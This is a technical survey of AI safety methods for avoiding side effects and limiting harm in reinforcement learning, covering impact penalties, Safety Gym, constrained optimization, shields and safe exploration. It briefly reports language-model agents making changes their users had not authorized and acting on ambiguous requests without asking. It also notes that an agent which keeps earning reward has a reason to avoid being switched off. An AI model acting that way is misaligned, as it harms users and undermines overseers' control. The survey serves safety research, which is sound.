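Surprisingly, a single auxiliary reward was enough in SafeLife, even though nobody had chosen what it meant. In one of the 2019 grid worlds, AUP had needed about five random rewards. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many goals harder to reach at once, so almost any one goal can serve as a warning sign for the rest. If they are right, designers could use AUP to protect things they had never thought of.

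But this explanation doesn't fit two of their results well. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards made side effects worse, although more rewards should cover more kinds of damage. The learned estimates for the extra rewards may have been poor.

The choice of reward also mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the autoencoder's number with a random weighted sum of the picture's pixels, side effects fell by 48% on the task with spawners but only slightly, if at all, on the other three tasks. The autoencoder's output was less arbitrary than the word "random" suggests, because the autoencoder had learned something about how the game looks. AUP agents also learned the main task unusually fast, and Turner and colleagues wonder whether the penalty partly acted as a hint about how to play. The experiment shows that a designer can reduce side effects without listing them, but it doesn't show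 why this works, so it is unclear whether it would work outside the game, such as in a kitchen.

### The unsolved problems of 2021

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes what these methods still lacked. Some of the problems come from using inaction as the baseline. Doing nothing is safe for a cleaning robot, but a car on a motorway would crash. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the car would not be penalized for damage that the crash would also cause.

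Offsetting is also harder to handle than the vase example suggests, because no existing baseline allows good offsetting, such as closing the front door, while preventing bad offsetting, such as putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues had proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, for instance at every step the vase is off the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that many tasks have no final state to reward, that a large enough reward could outweigh new side effects, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward has a reason to avoid being switched off.

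The simulated futures are also misleading because they assume that the agent takes one action and then stays idle. If a robot jumps, the simulation leaves out the movements it would make to land, so every jump looks like a fall.

Chaotic systems also make side effects hard to penalize. Almost anything an agent does will eventually alter the weather, and the better it predicts, the more such changes it will find. If the penalty weight λ is high, the agent never moves, but a λ low enough to let it move may not prevent real damage. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent, instead of two exact futures. SafeLife's side-effect score works roughly this way, but it is used only to test agents, not to train them.

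Tuning λ is risky even in environments where little changes on its own. A designer can start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the range of good values may be narrow, and a single reduction can take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm. In SafeLife, a final λ of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

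The deepest problem on the list is that a measure of change cannot distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction produces a little poison and another produces a lot of oxygen, the system will choose the one that produces poison. It would also have a reason not to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. AUP can in principle account for such differences if the designer chooses auxiliary rewards that reflect them, but the designer would then be specifying values again, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

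### Learning what people mind

An agent can also learn from people what it should leave unchanged. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh designed an agent that asks its supervisor which features of the world it may change, choosing the questions that will help it most. Rohin Shah and colleagues designed an agent that learns from the state of the room when it arrives. An intact vase in a busy hallway suggests that people have been walking around it, so the agent should do the same.

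Both methods can treat poison and oxygen differently, which a general penalty can't. But someone has to supply both methods with a description of the world in terms of meaningful features, such as "vase intact". Krakovna and colleagues add that Shah's method uses the starting state as its baseline, so it would probably also interfere with the sushi. They are unsure how well an agent could learn a general rule from human feedback, since that depends on the variety of situations in which it gets feedback.

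The two approaches could work together. Lindner and colleagues propose that the agent treat a high impact penalty as a signal to stop and ask a person. The general measure would only have to detect that a large change is coming, and the person would decide whether it is acceptable. This seems the most promising use for an imperfect measure, because a false alarm leads to a question instead of a failed task. It still depends on the measure detecting the harm and on the person understanding what the agent is about to do.

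### Few tests on language-model agents

Researchers have hardly tested these penalties on anything larger than SafeLife. The only direct test on language-model agents from 2025 or 2026 seems to be *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026). It keeps the form of AUP's penalty but replaces the Q functions with scores from smaller language models, each of which looks for one kind of wrongdoing. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for a proposed action and for the most cautious action available. After each step, λ changes by

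η(ℓₜ − α)

where ℓₜ is the harm just observed, α is the rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty thus gets heavier after a violation and lighter after a safe step, so nobody has to guess λ in advance. In text-based adventure games, the method reduced ethical violations, and with a moderate target it cost little reward.

Overman and Bayati also prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed α if the cautious action is always harmless and someone observes each violation. These are strong conditions. Someone must, in effect, tell the agent which harms to look for, so the method falls short of a penalty that protects things nobody thought of. The guarantee also limits only the average rate of harm, which offers little protection if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

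Other recent work goes back to listing harms. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) penalized a small language model for destructive commands that a program can recognize, such as deleting a whole directory. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per task, but task success was low in both cases, at about 10% and 12%. Agents trained with the penalty alone, and no reward for finishing the task, stopped completing any tasks, much like the SafeLife agents with a high λ.

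*Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by its effect instead of listing forbidden actions. A tool is "destructive" if nobody can undo its result, so sending an email counts because the recipient will have read it. This is close to the idea behind reachability, but a person judges in advance what is reversible. Small models trained on tools labeled this way learned to ask before using destructive ones, but they asked much less often with tools they had not seen before.

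Language models cause side effects in ordinary office work often enough to make a better method worth having. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted every change the user had not authorized. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of runs, with rates from 5.5% for the best model to 25.9% for the worst. In a typical case, an agent answered a customer's email as asked but also commented on an internal ticket.

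The paper also reports unauthorized changes in 12.8% of successful runs, but that figure includes deliberately ambiguous requests, for which the right response was to ask a question and a run could count as successful automatically. Among clear requests, the rate in successful runs was 4.1%. On the ambiguous ones, such as a request to forward "the" email from Alice when there were two, the models made a change without asking 38.8% of the time, although they had been instructed to ask. An agent that is supposed to learn what people mind by asking them would need to recognize when it is uncertain.

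## Safety Gym: learning under a limit on harm

An impact penalty works only if its weight is right, and SafeLife's agents stopped moving when the weight was too high. Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the weight with a limit. The designer specifies which harms count and how much of each is acceptable, and the training program sets the penalties accordingly. The method can't prevent harms the designer left out, but it gives much better control over known ones.

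Many tests of the idea use OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated robot tasks, or its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023).

### Robots among hazards

Safety Gym has three robots. Point slides and turns on a flat floor, Car has two driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. The robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a marked spot. Each time it succeeds, a new target appears, until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. It also earns some reward just for moving in the right direction.

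The robot is supposed to avoid hazards (circles on the floor that it can drive through), vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each step on which it does something unsafe adds 1 to a separate total called the cost. The layout changes with each episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe route.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat each task as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). This is an ordinary Markov decision process with a cost function and a limit d added, and the aim is to solve

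max over π of J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r(π) is the expected total reward under policy π and J_c(π) is the expected total cost. They set d to 25, so a robot may do something unsafe on an average of 25 of its 1,000 steps. Nobody can calculate beforehand which fixed penalty would produce that result, but anyone can understand the limit.

Suppose a robot has only two policies. The fast one earns a reward of 10 per episode at a cost of 40, and the slow one earns 6 at a cost of 10. If the average cost may not exceed 25, the fast policy is forbidden and the slow one stays further below the limit than it needs to. The best solution is to choose between them by tossing a coin before each episode. This gives an average reward of 8 at an average cost of exactly 25, but half of the episodes still have a cost of 40. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha,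 Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the general result to Eitan Altman, who showed in 1999 that the best policy in a CMDP may have to act at random.

### Finding the price of harm

The most common way to train an agent under a limit is the Lagrangian method. It combines reward and cost in one formula,

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ · (J_c(π) − d)

where λ is the price of one unit of cost. The program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and measures the average cost. It then changes the policy slightly to increase the penalized reward, r − λc, and updates the price:

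λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_c(π) − d))

The penalty weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The step size α controls how fast the weight changes.

In the example, the fast policy scores 10 − 40λ and the slow one scores 6 − 10λ, so they are equally good when the penalty weight λ is 4/30, or about 0.13. The fast policy is better at λ = 0.1, where it scores 6 and the slow one 5, but worse at λ = 0.2, where the scores are 2 and 4.

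Suppose the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.12, α is 0.002, and the robot always switches to whichever policy is worth more. It picks the fast policy and exceeds the limit by 15, so the multiplier rises by 0.03 to 0.15. Now the slow policy is worth more. It stays 15 below the limit, so the multiplier falls back to 0.12, and the robot alternates between the two policies forever. Its average over many episodes matches the coin toss, but it never has a single policy that makes good use of the limit.

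Real policies change gradually, which causes a different kind of oscillation. The penalty weight rises as long as the cost is above the limit of 25, so it peaks when the cost comes down to 25 and then keeps pushing the cost lower. Once the cost is below the limit, the weight falls until the cost has climbed back to 25. By then the weight may be too low to stop the cost from rising well above the limit.

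Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw the cost oscillate or overshoot in most Safety Gym tasks. They borrowed a remedy from the controllers that keep ovens and engines steady. With e = J_c(π) − d, the price becomes

λ = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (rate of change of e)

and never goes below zero. The ordinary method uses only the middle term, which responds slowly because it depends on the whole history. The first term falls as soon as the cost does, and adding it damped the oscillations. Researchers are still refining the controller. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and treats both earlier methods as special cases.

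### Limiting every update

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update. From the current policy πₖ, it looks for the next policy by solving

max over π of J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d and D(πₖ‖π) ≤ δ

D measures how much the probabilities of the robot's actions have changed, and δ keeps that change small. The policies that satisfy this second condition make up the trust region. CPO can't run every candidate policy to measure its cost, so it predicts the cost from steps it has already recorded, giving more weight to actions that the candidate would take more often than the current policy does. These predictions are reliable only for candidates close to the current policy.

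CPO calculates the penalty weight on harm from scratch for each update, which avoids the lag that makes λ oscillate. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that ignores the reward and reduces harm as much as possible.

Neither method keeps an agent within the limit early in training. The robot has to run into hazards to learn that they are dangerous. The weight that the Lagrangian method gives to harm also starts close to zero, at 0.001 in one widely used software library, so harm is barely penalized at first. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents with CPO and a Lagrangian method on two Safety Gym tasks, and both repeatedly broke the limit, especially early on but also after training had settled down. Avoiding harm during learning takes other methods, which the next section covers.

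### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested both approaches on 18 tasks. PPO and TRPO are standard training methods, and the Lagrangian versions add a penalty for harm, weighted by λ. The table gives averages at the end of training, as percentages of the figures for PPO without a limit.

| Method | Reward | Cost in excess of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 100% | 100% |
| TRPO, no limit | 109% | 113% |
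| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 2.6% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 33% | 1.8% |
| CPO | 78% | 59% |

The Lagrangian agents more or less kept to the limit but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but broke the limit on nearly every task, which Ray and colleagues attributed to errors in its approximations. This was surprising because Achiam's earlier paper had found the opposite.

The Lagrangian agents lost the most reward on hard tasks. Where obstacles were dense, they earned 13% and 15% of PPO's reward. With Doggo, they earned 0% and 5%, although Doggo learned to walk well under ordinary training. These figures come from only three runs per task, and the settings were tuned by hand, so better tuning might have changed the ranking.

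### What the limit applies to

The coin-tossing robot meets its limit on average, yet its cost is 40 in half of its episodes. A limit on average cost is sensible for battery use or motor wear, but poor for collisions with people.

Researchers have therefore tried stricter kinds of constraint. One limits the probability that an episode's cost is too high. Another limits the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 10%, a quantity known as the conditional value at risk. The strictest applies to every single run. Each of them leads to a different best policy for the robot with two speeds:

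| The limit of 25 applies to | Largest share of fast episodes | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average over all episodes | 50% | 8.0 | 25 |
| All but 10% of episodes | 10% | 6.4 | 13 |
| The average over the worst 10% of episodes | 5% | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Every episode | 0% | 6.0 | 10 |

The two middle rows look alike here, but they differ a lot when accidents are severe. If a fast episode cost 400 instead of 40, the limit on probability would still allow 10% of episodes to be fast, and the average cost would rise to 49. The limit on the worst 10% would allow only about 0.4% to be fast. The limit on probability does not depend on how bad the bad episodes are, so it suits harms that are all about equally serious.

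Some requirements apply at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm whose motors can break if the force exceeds a maximum even once. Enforcing a limit in each state requires a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state, which sets how heavily violations there are penalized. A neural network can supply these multipliers, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that using a network makes the oscillation worse, partly because it may assign large multipliers to safe states near hazards.

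### A limit of zero

If the limit is zero, most of the differences between these constraints disappear. Costs are never negative, so their average, whether over all episodes or only the worst 10%, can be zero only if practically every run has no violation. A limit on the probability of a violation would still allow violations in a set share of episodes. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that zero is the right limit wherever a violation would be a catastrophe.

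The older methods handle this badly. A Lagrange multiplier can only rise, because the measured harm is never below the limit, so the result depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value and how fast it rises. CPO spends much of its time on recovery steps, which can teach a robot to avoid the task.

Suppose the goal is in a room with a hazard. The robot could lower its cost by learning to steer around the hazard or by staying out of the room. A recovery step reduces cost as fast as it can, so it never makes the robot more likely to enter while there is any chance of touching the hazard inside. Wagner and colleagues prove this for a simple case. If the robot enters 30% of the time at the start, it will never enter more often than that, even after it learns to avoid the hazard almost perfectly.

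Their method, SB-TRPO, demands only part of the possible reduction in cost at each update:

J_c(π) ≤ J_c(πₖ) − β · (J_c(πₖ) − c*)

Here c* is the lowest cost of any policy in the trust region, and β is a fraction, usually 0.75. If the current cost is 20 and c* is 16, a recovery step would aim for 16. With β = 0.75, SB-TRPO has to reach 17 and can use the remaining freedom to increase reward.

In practice, the method calculates one step that would increase reward as much as possible and another that would reduce cost as much as possible, then blends them. Suppose the cost must fall by 3, and the first step would raise it by 2 while the second would lower it by 4. A blend of one-sixth of the first step and five-sixths of the second achieves this. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealized version ends up with the lowest possible cost and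 the highest reward available at that cost. The proof doesn't cover the practical version, which relies on estimates.

They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on the hardest versions of seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a limit of zero. The table shows two of the tasks. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proposed C-TRPO, a variant of CPO that reshapes the trust region to contain only safe policies. CUP makes an update and then moves the policy back towards the permitted set.

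| Method | Point reaches goals: reward | Episodes with no violation | Car pushes box: reward | Episodes with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 68% | 0.53 | 71% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 47% | −0.20 | 65% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 79% | −0.21 | 89% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 86% | −1.4 | 93% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 88% | −1.3 | 88% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 15% | −0.03 | 47% |

SB-TRPO is the only method in the table that earned a positive reward on both tasks and finished most episodes without a violation. A negative reward means the robot tended to move away from its target, so it would have earned more by standing still. Videos show similar behaviour on another task, where Car has to drive in circles inside a boundary. CPO's agents shuffled back and forth near the middle, which was safe but earned little reward.

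On the two goal-reaching and two box-pushing tasks, SB-TRPO's agents committed at least one violation in 21% to 34% of episodes. Even the safest method for each task had violations in 7% to 16% of episodes, and it earned a negative reward. The other three tasks were much easier, and SB-TRPO avoided violations on them in at least 98% of episodes.

The Point robot's average cost on the goal task was 18. It would have met the usual limit of 25, even though about a third of its episodes included a violation.

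### What safety costs

Making an agent a little safer can greatly reduce its reward. In one variant of SB-TRPO, which uses a second network to estimate future reward and cost, Wagner and colleagues raised β from 0.75 to 0.8. The share of goal-task episodes without a violation rose from 51% to 69%, but the reward earned in those episodes fell by roughly three-quarters. They describe their method as not overly sensitive to β, but this variant seems more sensitive than that description suggests.

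SB-TRPO's lead also depends partly on the cost limit set for the older methods. When Wagner and colleagues allowed those methods an average cost of 15, agents trained with C-TRPO stopped avoiding the goals. On the same task, they completed 66% of episodes without a violation, compared with 68% for SB-TRPO. Their safe reward, which counts any episode with a violation as zero, was 1.2, compared with 1.6 for SB-TRPO, a difference within the variation between runs. On the box-pushing task with the Point robot, SB-TRPO was still clearly safer.

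But a designer would have to find a suitable limit for every task. A limit of 15 helped with reaching goals, but with the same limit, a simulated swimming robot that had to stay below a set speed committed a violation in almost every episode. The limit, which was meant to define how much harm is acceptable, had become another setting to tune, like the weight of an impact penalty.

In *SafeMPO*, Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026) change how the policy reaches the permitted set. They first calculate improved action probabilities directly, without a network, in a way guaranteed to move closer to the set, and then train the policy network to copy the result. Moving gradually makes early training more stable, before the network has learned where the limits are. Even the simplest version matched or beat carefully tuned competing methods. They also prove that methods of this kind converge to the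 permitted set, though such a proof gives little information about how many violations occur on the way.

The last few violations may be the hardest to remove. In the goal-reaching and box-pushing tasks, the robot gets a cost signal only when it touches something, so it learns nothing from a near miss. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a "safety paradox" in which an agent collects fewer examples of violations as it gets safer, and its estimate of which states are safe gets worse. In a batch of 20,000 steps, a 1% violation rate gives the agent 200 examples to learn from, while a 0.1% rate gives it 20. Wagner and colleagues recommend adding safeguards that operate when the robot is in use, instead of relying on the trained policy alone.

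### Who writes the cost function

Everything so far assumes that the cost function is right. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it only moves the problem, because a designer who forgets something in the reward can forget it in the cost as well. Safety Gym contains a deliberate example. The easier version of the goal task includes a vase, but hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so an agent could hit it in every episode and still have a perfect safety score.

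Ray and colleagues accept that someone has to specify the costs, but they think it helps to keep them separate from the reward. A reward for assembling one product is little help in learning to assemble another, while a rule against hitting people applies to both jobs. They also point out that any method for learning rewards from people could learn costs instead.

Inverse constraint learning does this from demonstrations. The program knows the reward and watches an expert who is obeying some unknown constraint. It trains a policy π̂ to earn as much as possible, then looks for the cost function c that best separates this policy from the expert's policy π_E:

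ĉ = the c that maximizes J_c(π̂) − J_c(π_E)

If the expert always walks around a patch of floor that the trained policy crosses, the best choice of c penalizes stepping on the patch. The program trains a new policy under this constraint, compares it with the expert, and repeats.

However, the expert may have avoided the patch for some harmless reason, and the demonstrations contain no evidence of a hazard that was never on a high-reward route. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses demonstrations of several tasks, which should help with both problems because different tasks call for different routes.

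A learned constraint may also transfer less well than Ray and colleagues hoped. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that the method identifies the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. For a car, these include states where it is too close to a wall to stop. Better brakes would shrink that set of states, so a constraint learned from one car could be wrong for another.

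Other methods learn from people's judgements. In Safe RLHF, which researchers have used to train language models, people compare pairs of answers, and the program learns a reward function and a cost function from their choices. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that both this approach and inverse constraint learning need someone to separate the task from safety first, either by supplying the task's reward or by labelling the two kinds of preference separately. Real preferences usually mix several aims, and the paper's method aims to learn safe behaviour from them without being told what they are.

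A cost function learned by a neural network will also have errors. An agent trained to maximize reward while keeping its predicted cost low will tend towards states where the prediction is too low, much as agents exploit errors in a learned reward. Engineers can at least read a handwritten cost function and notice an omission, such as assigning no cost to breaking a vase.

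## Robots that learn from a policy known to be safe

A Safety Gym robot learns that hazards are dangerous by driving into them, which does no harm because the robot is simulated, but a real robot's first mistake may destroy it. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, distinguishes learning a safe policy, where only the final behaviour matters, from learning safely, where every trial during training matters too. Engineers can often train a safe policy in a simulator and copy it to the real robot. The robot needs to learn safely when no simulator is accurate enough, or when the policy still needs tuning on the real machine.

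### Two doors

Suppose a robot faces two doors that look exactly alike. One leads to its goal, and the other opens onto a shaft that will destroy it. The robot has no data before its first trial, so wherever the shaft is, it opens the left door with probability q and the right door with probability 1 − q. If the shaft is on the left, the robot is destroyed with probability q, and if it is on the right, with probability 1 − q. One of these probabilities is at least a half, so for any learning method there is an arrangement of the doors in which the robot is destroyed at least half the time.

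The robot could refuse to open either door, but then it would never reach the goal. The designer would also have to know that standing still is harmless, which is true for a wheeled robot on a flat floor but not for a drone in flight. Any guarantee of safe exploration therefore depends on something the designer knew beforehand. Researchers have mainly used three kinds of knowledge: a bound on how quickly danger can increase, a model of the environment, and a policy that already behaves safely.

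### Expanding a safe region

Suppose a robot measures a cost of 0.4 where it stands, the limit is 1.0, and the designer knows that the cost rises by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. The robot can then safely move

(1.0 − 0.4) / 0.2 = 3 units

in any direction. If it measures a cost of 0.5 when it gets there, it can go another 2.5 units from that point, and the safe region grows with each measurement. If its sensor can be wrong by 0.1, the robot has to treat the first reading as 0.5 and stop after 2.5 units.

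A function whose rate of change has a fixed upper limit is called Lipschitz continuous. Yanan Sui and colleagues built a method on this property in 2015, and engineers have since used the method to tune real machines with a few adjustable settings. Robots that move need an extra check, because a state can be harmless in itself and still leave the robot unable to avoid harm. For example, a ball halfway down a slope has hit nothing yet, but it can't stop. Later methods therefore let the robot enter a state only if it can return to the region that is already known.

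The calculation becomes impractical for complicated robots. Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues extended the approach to continuous control in 2017, but they had to divide the possible states into a grid. The simulated HalfCheetah has a state of 17 numbers, so even ten intervals per number would produce 10¹⁷ cells. Their method also needed someone to reset the system after every time step.

### Shields

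A shield is a separate program that checks each action before the robot carries it out and replaces any action it classifies as unsafe. In Sauer's example, a car approaches a junction while another car comes from the right. The learning agent selects acceleration, but the shield makes the car brake.

To make this decision, the shield has to identify which states lead to a crash. One way is to start with the set of crash states and work backwards, repeatedly adding every state in which no available action avoids the set. A car travelling at speed v with a maximum braking rate b needs a distance of v²/2b to stop. At 20 metres per second and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. At that speed, the shield can let the agent take any action until the car is about to come within 25 metres of a wall.

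Engineers can write a shield by hand or derive it from a model, but both require knowledge of the environment. They can also train one from experience, but Sauer notes that learned shields are less accurate. Training a shield also requires examples of crashes, which engineers have to get somehow. In Sauer's experiments, whether shields or constrained training worked better depended on the task and on how well the settings were tuned.

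### Returning to a trusted policy

Many robots already have a controller that works safely but slowly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a controller, called a policy prior, as the starting point for learning. The prior may come from a simulator or from recorded data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, tries new behaviour on the real robot and switches to the prior whenever continuing might exceed a limit on total cost.

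SOOPER also learns a model of how the robot moves. The model consists of several neural networks trained on the same data, and the amount by which their predictions differ serves as a measure of uncertainty, σ. For any action a in state s, the algorithm estimates the cost of taking that action once and following the prior from then on:

Q(s, a) = expected sum of γᵏ · (cost + κσ) over the following steps k

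The constant κ sets how heavily uncertainty counts as a cost. At each step t, the robot takes the new policy's action only if

(cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(sₜ, aₜ) < d

where d is the limit. Otherwise it takes the prior's action.

Suppose the limit is 10, the robot has already used 4, and discounting is negligible. The new policy proposes a shortcut. The model predicts that the robot will use 3 more if the prior takes over after that action, and the uncertainty adds 4. The total is 11, so the robot takes the prior's slower route. After more episodes, the networks' predictions differ less and the uncertainty adds only 1. The total is then 8, so the robot may try the shortcut.

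Between episodes, the new policy trains in the learned model, where crashes do no damage. A simulated run ends as soon as the rule above would have handed control to the prior, and the policy receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would have earned from that point. The policy thus learns to avoid triggering the prior whenever it can safely earn more on its own. When Wendl and colleagues removed this early stopping, the policy never learned to avoid triggering the prior, because it got no signal that the prior had taken over.

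When planning in simulation, the policy also receives a bonus for visiting states where the uncertainty σ is high, even though high uncertainty restricts it on the real robot. Without the bonus, the robot might never collect the data needed to show that a better route is safe.

### What the guarantee covers

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode of learning. They also bound the cumulative regret, the total reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy. The bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of episodes, multiplied by a term for how hard the robot's movements are to learn. If that term grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. Earlier such guarantees applied only to the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during learning.

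The proof assumes that the movements, rewards and costs are all Lipschitz continuous, with known constants. It also assumes that the random disturbances are normally distributed and that the true movements lie within the model's stated uncertainty. Finally, the prior policy must satisfy the limit under every model that is plausible at the start.

The experiments meet these conditions only loosely. In the race-car task described below, the cost is zero just outside an obstacle and jumps when the car touches it, so it isn't Lipschitz continuous. Nobody has proved that disagreement between neural networks captures the true uncertainty, although Wendl and colleagues found it reliable in practice. The proof also requires a value of κ that includes the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ is 0.99, whereas the experiments treat κ as a tunable setting. The results are therefore evidence, separate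 from the theorem, that the design works.

### Simulated robots and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first trained priors in simulators with deliberate errors, such as the wrong friction, motor strength or pole length. They then continued training on the correct versions of five simulated tasks. The competing methods started from the same priors. CRPO and Primal-Dual are constrained learning methods like those in the previous section, and they don't guarantee safety during learning. SAILR, like SOOPER, switches to a backup policy.

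The comparison used each method's highest cost at any point in training, and SOOPER stayed within the limit on all five tasks. Its reward was about equal to or higher than that of any other method that also stayed within the limit. In another test, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior without a simulator, using two million recorded steps from a Safety Gym task. SOOPER again stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the other methods. It also worked on a pole-balancing task in which the agent's only input was three successive black-and-white images.

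These costs are averages over batches of 128 runs, so a single run could have gone over the limit. The theorem also limits only the expected cost.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in the controls and the motion-tracking system made the task harder. The prior came from a physics simulator. Over five training runs, the car stayed within its cost limit throughout and ended with about twice the prior's reward. In a second version, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

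The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so a fast crash counted for much more than a light touch. The car could therefore have touched a tyre and still stayed within the limit. Wendl and colleagues report hardware results only for SOOPER, so the evidence that it is safer than competing methods comes entirely from simulation.

One simulated navigation test shows why a working policy is more useful than an emergency brake. Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find. A robot whose backup policy only braked stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Robots that used a backup for safety but learned the task from scratch failed to learn it within 200 episodes. SOOPER's prior policy had been trained on the larger goal, so it already led the robot to roughly the right place.

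### A theory of zero violation

Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar guarantee for agents with several aims, such as speed and low energy use. One algorithm learns a policy for a fixed preference between the aims. The other explores without knowing the preference, then uses the stored data to calculate a policy for any preference. With high probability, every policy that either algorithm runs satisfies the limits in every episode, as do the policies calculated during planning and the one finally returned.

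The learner must start with a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and in the basic version it must also know that cost. Li and colleagues suggest a cautious rule-based controller as an example for self-driving cars. Before each episode, the algorithm calculates a pessimistic estimate u of the new policy's cost. If u is above the limit d, the algorithm runs the safe policy, with cost c₀, for the whole episode with probability

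ψ = (u − d) / (u − c₀)

and the new policy otherwise. If the limit is 25, the safe policy costs 10 and the pessimistic estimate is 40, ψ is 15/30, or one half. As data accumulate, the estimate might fall to 28, and ψ would drop to one sixth.

As in the coin toss example from the Safety Gym section, "zero constraint violation" means only that the expected cost stays within the limit, so single episodes can still exceed it. Li and colleagues also cover limits on the cost at a single step, but these too apply only to the expected cost. The theory doesn't cover a limit of zero, because it requires a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit, and no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

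The theory also assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the data required can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. The table shows how many times more episodes the proofs require for the same accuracy, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Change to the problem | Preference fixed beforehand | Preference chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many actions | 2 | 2 |
| Twice as many states | 8 | 16 |
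| Episodes twice as long, with limit and safe policy's cost doubled | 64 | 256 |
| Half the gap between the safe policy's cost and the limit | 16 | 16 |

The example room in the SafeLife section has about 100 million states, and the cube of that number is 10²⁴. These are upper bounds, so a real learner might need far fewer episodes. But nobody could use them to certify a robot of ordinary complexity, and the paper contains no experiments showing how loose they are.

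If the learner knows a safe policy but not its cost, it can measure the cost by running the policy repeatedly. This phase is safe but may be long. For example, suppose a million episodes are planned, each with 1,000 steps and a cost of at most 1 per step. If the limit is 25 per episode, the safe policy's cost is 10 and the allowed chance of failure is 1%, the upper bound on the length of this phase alone is about 704,000 episodes.

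If the learner knows only that a safe policy exists, it has to find one by trial and error, and the guarantee is weaker. The total violation stays below a constant however long training continues, but the constant isn't zero. We would expect this from the two-door example, in which the first violation destroys the robot.

### When the prior knowledge is wrong

All these guarantees depend on assumptions, so a robot can follow its safety rule and still cause an accident. In the first example, if the cost rises by 0.3 per unit of distance instead of 0.2, a robot that moves three units reaches a cost of 1.3, well above the limit. Measurements can't fully rule this out, because the cost may rise sharply between two measured points.

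A shield has the same weakness. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 50 metres to stop. A shield designed for a dry road will intervene 25 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it at about 14 metres per second.

Wendl and colleagues added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER still kept to its limits, although the disturbances did not have the form assumed in the proof and the priors had been trained without them. This worked because the priors were cautious enough to leave some room for error. With a prior that only just met the limit, the same disturbances might have made SOOPER exceed it.

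Most of the proofs also assume that the agent observes the full state, but a car's cameras can't see a child behind a parked van. In 2023, Steven Carr and colleagues built a shield that tracks every state consistent with what the agent has seen and done, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. In front of the two doors, it would track both arrangements and prevent the robot from opening either door until the robot found a way to tell them apart. This method needs an accurate description of which states could produce each observation. A tampered sensor, like those in the attacks on simulated robots, could lead the shield to discard the true state.

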